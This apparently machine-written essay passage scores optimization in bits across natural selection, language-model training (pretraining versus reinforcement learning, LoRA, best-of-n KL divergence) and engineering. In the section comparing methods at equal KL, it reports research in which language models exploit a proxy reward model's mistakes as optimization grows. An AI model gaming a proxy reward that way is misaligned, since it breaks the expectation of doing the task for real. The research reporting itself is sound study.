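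*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) presents a more recent proof, which includes the definition that Worden found missing. It compares two versions of the same population, one with selection and one without, both subject to mutation and chance. The information, D, is the KL divergence of the distribution of outcomes with selection from the distribution without it.

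This gives natural selection a baseline with a clear biological meaning and separates selection from luck. If brown-eyed families die out by chance, leaving a population with only blue eyes, the gain is one bit by Worden's definition, but D stays at zero.

The outcome can be defined at the level of the population, the genotype or the phenotype. X is the set of genotype frequencies in the population, G is the DNA of one individual drawn from it, and Z is a trait, such as the activity of a gene or whether a protein folds correctly. If selection fixes n bases exactly and leaves the rest to chance, D(G) is 2n bits. More often, selection only makes some bases more likely than others at a given position, and each such position contributes a fraction of a bit.

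Hledík and colleagues show that D(X) ≥ D(G) ≥ D(Z). Selection can't specify a trait more precisely than it specifies the genes behind it, and D(G) can be larger than D(Z) because some of selection's effect on the genes may have nothing to do with that trait. D(X) can be larger than D(G) because selection may change how varied a population is without changing the average frequency of any genotype.

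Under this definition, D(G) is only 0.46 bits after the first cull in MacKay's example. The cull raises the probability that each of the 10,000 independent switches is good from 0.5 to 0.504, which makes 40 more of them good. But D grows with the square of this shift. When 5,400 switches are good, D has reached 46 bits, and the next 30 good switches add about 7 bits in a single generation. The population therefore exceeds the 1-bit limit, but later than a count of good switches suggests.

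Hledík and colleagues prove that the gain in one generation has the limit

ΔD(X) ≤ kN⟨C⟩

Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, a measure of how much fitness varies, and the angle brackets mean its expected value. C equals the sum, over all genotypes, of each genotype's frequency times w log₂ w, where w is its relative fitness.

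Suppose half of a population has a relative fitness of 1.1 and the other half 0.9. Then C is ½(1.1 × log₂ 1.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9), or 0.0072 bits. For 10,000 sexually reproducing individuals, the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.0072, about 145 bits per generation. If instead half the population had no offspring and the other half had twice the population average, C would be 1 bit and the limit 20,000 bits. The older 1-bit limits don't include the population size, N, as a factor.

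For humans, Hledík and colleagues take N = 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 bits, which gives a limit of 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations that is 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of what the genome could hold. They think humans are unlikely to have gained this much, since some selection was probably strong, which raises the cost, and some of it was later reversed. The proof does not assume that fitness is additive, so Worden's objection doesn't affect the limit, only how close real populations come to it.

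### Why weak selection costs least

Populations come closest when selection on each gene is weak. Suppose one of 100 individuals carries a single copy of a new variant. Without selection, the variant has a 1% chance of spreading to everyone. If selection lets only its carrier reproduce, the variant is certain to spread. This adds log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, of information and takes 6.6 bits of selection, so each bit of selection yields one bit of information. With much weaker selection, the chance of spreading rises only slightly above 1%, but each bit of selection yields up to 100 bits of information. Strong selection is less efficient because some of it goes into making the variant spread faster than it would by chance, and only the end state counts as information.

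Selection also has to preserve information against mutation. Eventually it removes errors only as fast as copying introduces them, so D stops growing, but the cost continues in every generation. Hledík and colleagues call this maintenance, and they have results for particular models but no general bound. For a single gene with two variants and a mutation rate μ, strong selection maintains about (ln 2)/μ bits for each bit of cost per generation, and weak selection maintains up to N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)]. With N = 100 and μ = 10⁻⁴, these are about 6,900 and 960,000 bits.

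A single weakly selected gene holds very little information, so the efficiency of weak selection matters only when there are many such genes. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites that all affected the same trait and each changed fitness by 1%. At a typical site, the better variant was present only about two-thirds of the time, which amounts to 0.088 bits. Together, the sites held 88 bits and required 0.0012 bits per generation. By the strong-selection formula, the same 88 bits would require about 50 times as much.

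This efficiency also depends on recombination. In a larger simulation with 10,000 sites, a population without recombination maintained less information at every level of cost, because good and bad variants in the same genome spread or disappeared together. Even with recombination, selection became less efficient once the cost rose to about 0.1 bits, because chance associations between sites began to interfere.

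### What a genome can hold

A rate in bits per generation doesn't measure how much information a genome holds now. The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases. Each base is one of four letters and can hold at most two bits, so the genome can hold at most about 6.2 billion bits. At 600 bits per generation, a lineage would reach that limit in about ten million generations. A long-lived lineage must therefore spend most of its history far below that rate, or lose old information as it gains new.

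Most of the genome shows no sign of selection. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, cite evidence that changes to at least 7% of it would typically reduce fitness, while Hledík and colleagues put the share under detectable selection at less than 15%. At two bits per base, 7% of the genome comes to about 49 megabytes, already twice the limit Yudkowsky calculated.

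Peck and Waxman call this count naive and use the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed in the late 1980s, to show how badly it can fail. The model starts from a random genome and adds beneficial mutations until any further single change would reduce fitness. If the bases act independently, about 75% of them change, and the final genome is the best one possible. If every base affects the value of every other, a genome of five million bases reaches the stopping point after about 17 mutations. Because any single change would then be harmful, by this count selection has contributed 10 million bits, although nearly all of the sequence is still random. Real genomes lie between the two cases.

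The count can also be too low. The sites in the 1,000-site simulation would be hard to detect individually, yet together they held 88 bits. Hledík and colleagues suggest that regions with no detectable selection could hold a good deal of information about traits such as height, while the detectable regions hold less than two bits per base because other sequences would often work as well. The upper limit of 6.2 billion bits is therefore firm, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much information selection has accumulated within it.

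Peck and Waxman propose measuring "reproductive information" instead. This is the drop in uncertainty about an organism's characteristics when someone who already knows the fitness of every possible type also takes natural selection into account. It applies to visible traits as well as DNA, and even to groups of organisms, but the fitness values are hard to get.

### How long one improvement takes

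Even a mutation with a large advantage spreads slowly. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the time for a beneficial mutation to reach a whole population of N as 2 ln(N)/s generations, where s is its advantage. For a 3% advantage and a population of 100,000, this is 2 × 11.5/0.03, or about 768 generations. The mutation takes half of that time to spread from one copy to half the population, and the other half to replace the remaining rivals. At 25 years per human generation, 768 generations take about 19,000 years. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes take about 11 days, so a rate per generation must be converted before it can be compared with a rate per year.

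The 768 generations apply only to a mutation that spreads through the whole population. Its chance of doing so is about 2s, or 6%, because most new mutations disappear by bad luck while still rare. In a population of a million, with one copying error per 10⁸ bases, the same mutation might not turn up again for 100 generations.

In this example, if each individual carries one copy of the gene, a mutation with no advantage would take over a population of 100,000 with probability 1/100,000. A takeover therefore scores 16.6 tail bits, or about 0.02 bits per generation over the 768 generations. The KL divergence, which also allows for the 94% of cases where the mutation is lost, is only 0.67 bits.

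A population can still gain much more than this in total, because thousands of variants can spread at the same time. Adaptations whose parts depend on each other don't benefit in the same way. Yudkowsky describes a variant B that gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that already have A. While only 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading to the whole population is 0.1%. In practice, B can't spread until A is more common, whereas a programmer can write both parts in an afternoon.

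### When the environment moves the target

Fitness depends on where and when an organism lives, so Peck and Waxman define it for one place at one time. Suppose selection during a long cold period raises the share of thick-furred animals to 90%, compared with 50% without selection. D is then 0.53 bits. If the climate warms and thick fur becomes a handicap, D remains 0.53 bits, because it measures how far selection has moved the population, whether or not the result is still useful. Tail bits do depend on the ordering, so a thick-furred animal that scored 1 bit in the cold scores 0 in the warm.

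Selection then starts to favour thin fur. D falls to zero when half the population has thin fur, and climbs back to 0.53 bits when 90% do. Selection has now acted for two long periods, but the genome holds no more information than it did after the first.

One alternative is to score each generation against the one before. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* (Carvajal-Rodríguez, 2024) does this by adding the KL divergences between the old and new frequencies in both directions. The sum is also the average change that selection causes in the logarithm of relative fitness. When a variant goes from 50% to 60%, the score is 0.059 bits, and when it goes back to 50%, it scores another 0.059. The total of 0.117 bits measures the activity of selection, even though the population is back where it began. Calculating a score takes only two surveys of the population, but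 chance can also change the frequencies, so a positive score doesn't prove that selection was responsible.

Selection also limits how fast a trait can change at any moment. Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues (2022), in *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes*, start from the known result that a trait's average, measured in standard deviations, can't change faster than the standard deviation of fitness. If heights have a standard deviation of 6 cm and fitness has one of 0.1 per generation, average height can change by at most 0.6 cm per generation. They then derive a bound that separates the effect of selection from that of mutation and is often tighter when selection dominates. Their model assumes a constant environment, with fixed growth and mutation rates, so it can't be used to tell how much of the change will still be an improvement after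 the environment changes.

Other species are part of the environment too. Selection for faster foxes changes which rabbits are fit, and selection for faster rabbits does the same to foxes. Both populations could gain bits for thousands of generations and end up running much faster, while the foxes catch the same share of rabbits as before. An experimenter can avoid this problem by keeping bacteria in a flask under constant conditions. To score a wild lineage, someone would have to reconstruct what counted as fit in each period, and fossils record very little of that.

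## Scoring gradient training in bits

Gradient descent is much easier to score than a lineage evolving in the wild, because a developer can log every batch of data and every loss or reward, and can keep a copy of the model from before training. One kind of score estimates how many bits of information the training signal provides to the model. Another uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model.

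### Bits received per token and per episode

When a model gives the actual next token a probability p, seeing that token provides −log₂ p bits of information. This is also the model's loss on the token, if the loss is calculated with base-2 logarithms. The philosopher Toby Ord used this measure to compare pretraining with reinforcement learning in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

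GPT-3 uses about 50,000 different tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, so specifying one from scratch takes about 16 bits. Once a model's predictions reflect how common each token is, this drops to about 11 bits. Later in training, the model also uses the preceding text, which makes the next token much easier to predict. Ord estimates the remaining surprise at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

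He checked the last figure against rough numbers for GPT-4. Its roughly 10¹² parameters take up about 3 × 10¹³ bits, or about 3 bits for each of the roughly 10¹³ training tokens. The match depends on allowing about 30 bits per parameter. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights could store only 1.6 bits per token. The storage figure is a capacity, like the 6.2 billion bits a human genome can hold, and the weights may contain much less information.

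The 3 bits also include surprise that training cannot remove, such as the digits of a stranger's phone number. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 3.1 to 3.0 bits per token while a model trains on a billion tokens. The model receives about 3 billion bits, but its predictions during training are on average only 0.05 bits per token worse than the finished model's would be, so it absorbs only about 50 million bits.

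The loss also depends on the model and the text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed comparing developers' models by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits, and published OpenAI's own record. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from these data that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The test text was OpenAI's own code, so we can't use these results to update Ord's figure of 3 bits for general text, but they show that any figure for bits per token should be given with a date and a dataset.

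Reinforcement learning provides much less information per token. When a computer can check the task, each whole attempt, or episode, is marked only as a success or failure, which provides at most 1 bit. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, and Ord takes 10,000 as a reasonable minimum for training on long reasoning. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses a million. At these lengths, an episode provides at most 0.0001 bits per token for long reasoning and 0.000001 for the software tasks.

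Dividing the 3 bits of late pretraining by these two figures gives ratios of 30,000 and 3 million. The 16 bits of early pretraining give 160,000 and 16 million. Ord himself gives a more cautious range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 per hour of training. He adds that all of these figures are upper limits, and that a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. A reward that gives partial credit could carry more than one bit, up to 32 if it were a 32-bit number, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few of those bits.

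A fuller account splits the rate into two factors:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

In pretraining a sample is one token, and in reinforcement learning it is one episode, which may take 10,000 or more times as much computation. The number of bits per sample depends on the pass rate p, the probability that the model gets the answer right. Showing the model the right answer gives it −log₂ p bits, which is large when p is small. Telling it only whether its own answer was right gives it, on average, the entropy of that verdict, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. The table compares the two for a question with a single one-token answer.

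| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from "right" or "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Verdicts provide more information than answers when the pass rate is above 50%, but little of a model's training happens there. Scaling laws suggest that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes a similar amount of computation. Four of the five tenfold rises from 1 in 100,000 to 100% happen below 10%, where a verdict provides less than half a bit and the answer more than 3. This is one reason developers start reinforcement learning from a pretrained model and choose problems of suitable difficulty. In games, an opponent of equal strength keeps the pass rate near 50%.

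### How little of it the model needs to store

If reinforcement learning delivers so few bits, a small change to a model should be enough to store them. The AI company Thinking Machines tested this using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For each weight matrix, the adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices. The rank is their shared narrow dimension, so at rank 1 the two matrices are a single column and a single row.

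Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that in supervised training, where every token has its own loss, low-rank adapters fell behind full training once they ran out of capacity. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, rank-1 adapters did as well as full training. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. At no more than one bit per attempt, it delivered at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters, enough to store this at one bit per parameter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, trained for 5.3 million episodes in total, which by the same count delivered at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte.

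In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the adapter much further, to 13 trained numbers that take up 26 bytes. Each number controls the strength of a fixed random pattern of changes to the network. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, training these numbers with reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a model with about 7.6 billion parameters from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same numbers on worked solutions reached 83%.

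Twenty-six bytes are 208 bits, so the run had only 2²⁰⁸ possible outcomes. It produced 90,000 verdicts, from four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes. Each verdict carried at most one bit, so the finished model kept at most 208 of up to 90,000 bits, and those were enough for most of the improvement.

The pretrained model supplied nearly all of the ability. Morris and colleagues note that this model family may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The size of the gain also depends on the set-up. In a second set of experiments, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% with 13 trained parameters. Its average over six maths tests rose more, from 40.3% to 50.1%, and reached 55.2% when all its parameters were trained.

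### Which bits matter for the task

Reinforcement learning often improves a language model within tens of steps, although the number of bits it receives suggests it should be a very weak optimizer. A few hundred or a few thousand steps can take the model from rare success on a task to near-perfect performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 episodes per step, so at no more than one bit per episode, ten steps deliver at most 5,120 bits. A model can receive 160 million bits from ten pretraining steps on a million tokens each and still be unable to write a sentence.

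That comparison favors reinforcement learning, which starts from a model that pretraining has already made capable. A fairer comparison starts both methods from the same model, with one method collecting the model's own successful attempts and training on them token by token, as in pretraining. In practice, this kind of self-imitation usually does worse than reinforcement learning, even though it gets a loss from every token and reinforcement learning gets only one reward per attempt. Counting bits would wrongly predict that self-imitation easily does better.

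The text is much the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the objective. Next-token training rewards the model for predicting everything in the text, including which of two synonyms appears and where lines break. Almost none of this affects whether the answer is right, so the gradients push toward success but also in many unrelated directions. The reward at the end of an episode carries very little information, but that information is about success.

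Morris and colleagues explain in similar terms why such a small adapter is enough. When a model makes many attempts at a problem, the features that help tend to occur with high rewards, while the rest occur about equally with high and low rewards. Over many attempts, the useful changes add up and the others roughly cancel. A worked solution has no reward attached, so supervised training has to give its incidental details the same weight as its reasoning.

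Late in a pretraining run, the loss often levels off because random variation between batches hides the smaller improvements. If developers then reduce the step size, the loss can drop sharply within hundreds or thousands of steps. This happens because the updates average out more of the noise, even though the text carries no more bits per token. The improvement is spread across everything the text contains, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates its gains on one kind of task.

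One can accept the bit count and still make this argument, which is only about what the count implies. Reinforcement learning can make a change that needs few bits, such as using an existing skill more reliably, but it can't practically teach a language from scratch, which needs a great many. That fits the history of game-playing programs, which started with no knowledge and often needed enormous amounts of play. It also explains why developers now add a stage of "mid-training" on text that resembles the target task, so that the model is already close to doing the task when reinforcement learning begins.

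Ord acknowledges much of this in his caveats. He notes that the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board has little value, while the success of an attempt nearly always matters to the task. He guesses that the shortage of bits limits how broadly a model learns, not how deeply. If so, reinforcement learning would make models very strong at the tasks developers choose but give them few unexpected abilities elsewhere.

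Not every reward bit is useful. An attempt can fail because the model put its final answer in the wrong format, and the verdict doesn't show which of 10,000 tokens caused the failure. But the objection does rule out any ranking based on raw bits. If a helper read out 100 random digits after every try at Dawkins's lock, the searcher would receive another 332 bits per try but wouldn't open the lock any sooner.

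A bit count therefore has to specify what the bits are about, because only bits about the target ordering can help. Nobody knows how to separate those from the rest in a trillion tokens of text. The raw count is still an upper bound, since a thousand yes-or-no verdicts can distinguish at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Comparing a bit per episode with a bit per generation of natural selection requires the same caution, because the two concern different targets.

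### Distance moved from the starting model

Calculating the KL divergence from the starting model does not require knowing what the training data contained. It also gives a score per answer, whereas bits received are a total for the whole training run.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest case, because it requires no training and the calculation is short. Suppose that we rank all possible answers by reward and give each a position u between 0 and 1, where u is the share of the model's answers that do no better. One random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density. Since ln u averages −1/n for the best of n, the result is:

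KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or 5.91 nats, which is 8.5 bits.

Tail bits give a higher score than KL divergence. An answer at position u scores −log₂(1 − u), because a baseline answer has probability 1 − u of matching or beating it. The best of n answers averages (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)/ln 2 tail bits, which is 10.8 when n is 1,000. Much of the gap is luck, since a single unselected answer averages 1.44 tail bits but has a KL divergence of zero. A third method, the simplest score for natural selection, counts survivors. Keeping one candidate in 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or 10.0, halvings, each worth one bit. A comparison between selection in a population and selection among a model's answers has to use the same one of these three formulas for both.

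The KL formula also gives only an upper bound, though researchers long assumed it was exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a higher reward for 1. The best of n is 0 only if all n outputs are 0, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the output is almost certain to be 1, and the true KL divergence approaches 1 bit without exceeding it. The formula gives 2.0 bits for ten samples and 8.5 bits for 1,000.

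The error comes from treating the answers as a continuous scale. In their derivation, Beirami and colleagues give each answer a stretch of the line from 0 to 1, as long as its probability. Best-of-n then amounts to picking n random points, taking the highest, and reporting which stretch it falls in. The formula is right for the exact position of the point. Reporting only the stretch discards detail, which can't increase a KL divergence. The counterexample has only two stretches, so nearly all the detail is lost.

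The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For 1,000 samples, the error stays below 0.02 nats if no answer has a probability above one in 100 million. A paragraph of text usually meets this condition, but a one-word answer does not. Ties in the reward also make the formula inaccurate, even for long answers. If a checker only marks answers right or wrong and half are right, picking a random right answer from 1,000 attempts moves the distribution by about 1 bit, while the formula gives 8.5 bits.

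Even a correct KL figure isn't proportional to improvement. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n answers beats a single answer from the starting model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. That limit rises only from 91% for ten samples to 99.9% for 1,000, while the KL formula rises from 2.0 bits to 8.5. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 answers averages 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The best of a million, at 18.5 bits, averages 4.9, which is only about one and a half times the gain at 8.5 bits.

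### Comparing methods at equal KL

Gao and colleagues ran the main early test of KL divergence as a common measure in 2022, and found that reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for a similar gain. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained other reward models, the proxies, to imitate its preferences. They then optimized language models against a proxy and scored the results with the original reward model. The score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to each method.

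In both cases the score rises with KL, peaks, and then falls as the language model exploits the proxy's mistakes. Within one method, the curves gave accurate predictions. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it still held at 60,000 samples (about 10 nats).

KL grows differently in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n always samples from the starting model, so its KL rises only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts where the last one ended, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods were more similar at equal proxy reward than at equal KL, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher true score. But proxy reward is specific to one reward model, so it can't serve as a unit for anything else.

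In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a replication with open models, best-of-n with 12,500 samples reached a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats, while some reinforcement learning runs exceeded 150. The experimenters caution that they calculated the two figures differently. Taken at face value, best-of-n would need more than 10⁶⁵ samples to reach 150 nats. Long answers make such totals easier to reach because KL adds up over tokens, so a shift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens.

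*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these curves to methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Theory has since clarified why the methods differ. For any KL budget, the best possible policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by an exponential function of the answer's reward. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved that best-of-n approaches this policy for long outputs, if the tokens are independent and each adds separately to the reward. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) extended the proof to outputs in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier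 ones.

Reinforcement learning with a KL limit has the same ideal policy as its target, so the extra KL that Gao and colleagues measured probably comes from the training procedure rather than the goal. One remedy is to score each method by the smallest KL that could have produced its expected reward, as Garrabrant's measure does. Two methods that reach the same reward from the same starting model then get the same score, even if one changed the model more than necessary. This requires a shared starting model and reward, which natural selection and engineering don't have.

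Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connected the distance a model moves with the information it receives. They assumed that true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that a proxy learns them from M comparisons between pairs of answers. The average gain in true reward then can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL budget in nats and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Whichever term is smaller sets the limit. With 300,000 comparisons and p at its maximum of 1, the second term is 13.3 nats, so moving further than that can't raise the ceiling. The comparisons deliver up to 300,000 bits in total but justify a move of only about 19 bits per answer. When data are the limit, doubling the ceiling takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons, which turns 1,000 into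 a trillion.

In experiments with proxies of three sizes, the predicted dependence on M accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true reward. The fit was about equally good for best-of-n and for a calculated version of the ideal policy. Aouad and colleagues have not tested the law on reinforcement learning, which used much more KL in the 2022 experiment.

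## Scoring engineering in bits

Engineering is the hardest of the three processes to score because most of its rejected candidates never existed, so there is no population to count. A developer can log every step of a training run, and a biologist can count the animals that die without offspring. But an engineer who designs a bridge usually builds only one. The alternatives were a few sketches, the dimensions the engineer ruled out with a stress equation, and far more designs that the engineer never considered.

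### Candidates that nobody builds

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, divides optimization into two types. A selection process, such as natural selection, can try any candidate and get a score for it, and only the final choice matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path, and every decision along the way affects what it can do next. Scoring a selector is fairly objective, because an observer can compare its choice with a random candidate from the same set. A controller produces only one outcome, so the observer has to judge what an unoptimized path would have looked like.

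Engineering mixes the two. A later LessWrong post with a similar title, *Control vs Selection*, gives the example of someone who considers a few blueprints and builds only one house. If there were eight blueprints, counting survivors gives 3 bits, but this leaves out the work of drawing eight blueprints that already avoid nearly every useless way to arrange the bricks. When an engineer calculates the thickness of a beam from a formula, there are no rejected candidates, even in thought. The count is then zero bits, although perhaps only one thickness in a thousand would have worked.

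A search inside someone's head or computer can also have two scores. Demski's example is a chess program, which considers many moves but plays only one. We can score how well it chooses among the moves in its model or how well it does in the actual game. Suppose an engineer simulates 1,000 wing shapes and builds the one that ranks first. Within the simulation, that choice scores 10.0 bits. If the same shape would have ranked 30th in wind-tunnel tests of all 1,000, its real score is only 5.1 bits. Nobody will learn the real score, because that would require building and testing the other 999 wings.

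*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (Wentworth, 2021) distinguishes searches by where they take place. Suppose we have a pile of rocks and want the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. We could compare each rock on a balance with the reference and with the best rock so far, which is a search in the territory. Or we could weigh every rock once, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and compare the numbers, which is a search in a map. Making the map takes extra work and can add errors, for instance if the scale drifts. But we can also use it to answer later questions about the same rocks, so Wentworth calls it "a capital investment". A commenter added that someone has to decide in advance what to record, since a list of weights won't help find the most beautiful rock.

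Stress equations and tables of material strengths are maps of this kind, and thousands of projects share them. The records of any one project therefore cover only a small part of the search behind it. Wentworth also argues that an objective search space exists only in a model, even for evolution, which has sampled a tiny share of the possible DNA sequences. That is a fair point about baselines, but natural selection rejected real organisms that someone could have counted.

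### What one bit of observation can buy

If we can't count the designs an engineer rejected, we could try counting what the engineer learned. A measurement carries a definite number of bits, so a rule relating observation to optimization would at least give an upper limit on the engineer's optimization. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* recounts that Wentworth asked in 2023 how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can make possible, and conjectured that the answer was one. In his version of the problem, a system receives a random goal and acts, and its optimization is the number of bits about the goal that someone could work out from the result.

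The conjecture is false. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr_s, 2023) gives a counterexample that came from the discussion of Wentworth's question. The world contains a hidden key, and an action consists of a guess at the key followed by a message. If the guess is right, the message replaces the contents of a target region; otherwise nothing happens. If the key is one bit long and the message is 1,000 bits, someone who hasn't seen the key guesses it correctly half the time and so controls about 500 bits on average, while someone who has seen it controls all 1,000. One bit of observation therefore adds about 500 bits of optimization, and the gain grows without limit as the message gets longer. Passwords and safe combinations work the same way.

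The user also has to know how the lock works. To measure this knowledge, dr_s treats the world as a row of bits and its laws as a list of instructions, each naming the positions of four bits. In a world of a million bits, writing down one position takes 20 bits, so the instructions for a 1,000-bit message take 80,000 bits, far more than the optimization they allow. But the instructions repeat, so they can be written as a loop that runs 1,000 times, which takes only about 90 bits. Real laws of nature are regular in this way too, which is why engineers can do so much with a few equations.

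An older result seems to say the opposite. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that each bit a controller gathers about a system can lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than a blind controller could. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify a state that we don't know. The limit is

ΔH(sighted) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I

where ΔH is a reduction in entropy, and I is the number of bits that the controller's action shares with the starting state.

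Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can only flip it or leave it alone. If the controller acts without looking, it can't reduce the uncertainty. If it looks first, it can make sure the switch ends up off, so one bit of observation removes one bit of entropy. A sensor that is wrong 10% of the time provides 0.53 bits of information, which lets the controller remove 0.53 bits of entropy. If the controller also had a button that turned the switch off from either position, it would not need to look.

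The lock doesn't break this limit because the blind term doesn't depend on the lock's actual starting distribution. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) defines it as the most bits a blind controller could remove from any starting distribution, including one where the key is already certain. If the key is certain, a blind controller can replace 1,000 random bits with a fixed message, so the blind term is at least 1,000. One bit of observation raises the limit to at least 1,001, and the sighted controller removes 1,000. A blind controller facing the real, random key removes only about 500. So when both controllers start from the same situation, observing one bit still lets the sighted one remove about 500 more. The theorem allows this because the blind term already counts the 1,000 bits a blind controller could remove if the key were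 certain.

A game in *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* shows that some observations can reduce uncertainty much more than others. A computer picks a random string of five bits, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the output is all zeros. Otherwise, it is the computer's string. With the best strategy, a player who sees none of the computer's string leaves 4.94 bits of uncertainty about the output, and one who sees the first bit leaves 4.85. Extending the calculation, a player who sees four bits leaves 2.83, and one who sees all five leaves none. Seeing the first bit therefore reduces the uncertainty by less than a tenth of a bit, compared with almost three bits for seeing the last.

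The limit is even less useful for a long project, because it covers only a single action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the many-step version "very weak", because it guarantees only that some strategy stays within the limit, not that every strategy does.

A result can also have low entropy without being what an engineer wants. A machine that crushes every car into the same cube, for example, produces a very predictable result. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026) illustrates the problem with someone who has to go out suitably dressed for the weather. Staying at home always fails, so its outcome is certain and it counts as a perfect blind policy for reducing entropy. Touchette and Lloyd's limit therefore can't show that a person who is suitably dressed 99% of the time knows anything about the weather. The post proves a similar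 limit, with an added correction term, for steering toward a chosen distribution of outcomes, and this limit does show that the person knows something about the weather.

None of this sets an upper limit for engineering. Suppose an engineer tests the soil at a building site to find out which of eight equally common types it is. The test provides 3 bits. If a handbook has a standard foundation for each type, those 3 bits select a set of drawings that might take a million bits to store. A commenter on dr_s's post objected to this kind of accounting, arguing that a switch between two paths has only one bit of power and that most of the optimization went into building the switch. By the same argument, most of the optimization in this example went into designing the eight foundations.

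### Who gets credit for a known law

Suppose a machine has ten parameters with ten possible settings each, and only one of the 10¹⁰ combinations meets the specification. Picking that combination scores 33.2 bits against a baseline of random settings. If a known physical law fixes six of the parameters, the law accounts for 19.9 of those bits. The engineer still has to find the other four settings among 10,000 combinations, which scores 13.3 bits.

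| Baseline | Score of the finished design |
|---|---|
| Random settings for all ten parameters | 33.2 bits |
| The right law, then random settings for the other four | 13.3 bits |
| A random law from a handbook of 1,000, then random settings for the other four | 23.3 bits |

The last row assumes that only one law in the handbook gives the right settings. Recognising which law applies is a skill worth 10.0 bits here, which supports giving the engineer part of the credit for the law.

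The discoverer has a claim to all 19.9 bits, since nobody could have looked up the law before someone found it. But a thousand machines may depend on that one discovery. Crediting the discoverer for every use would give 19,900 bits, and the total would keep growing after the discoverer's death. Crediting Deep Blue's programmers raises the same problem. One could also argue that the discoverer added almost nothing if a rival was about to publish the same law.

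The third candidate is the culture that passed the law on through teachers, textbooks and professional standards. Removing each contributor in turn and measuring how far the score falls doesn't show how to divide the credit, because the losses overlap. The design loses 19.9 bits without the discovery, and the same 19.9 without the textbooks, because the engineer never hears of the law. Without the engineer, it loses all 33.2 bits, because nobody chooses any of the settings. These losses add up to about 73 bits, more than twice the design's score. We could scale them down to total 33.2, but that would be a convention about sharing credit, not a measurement.

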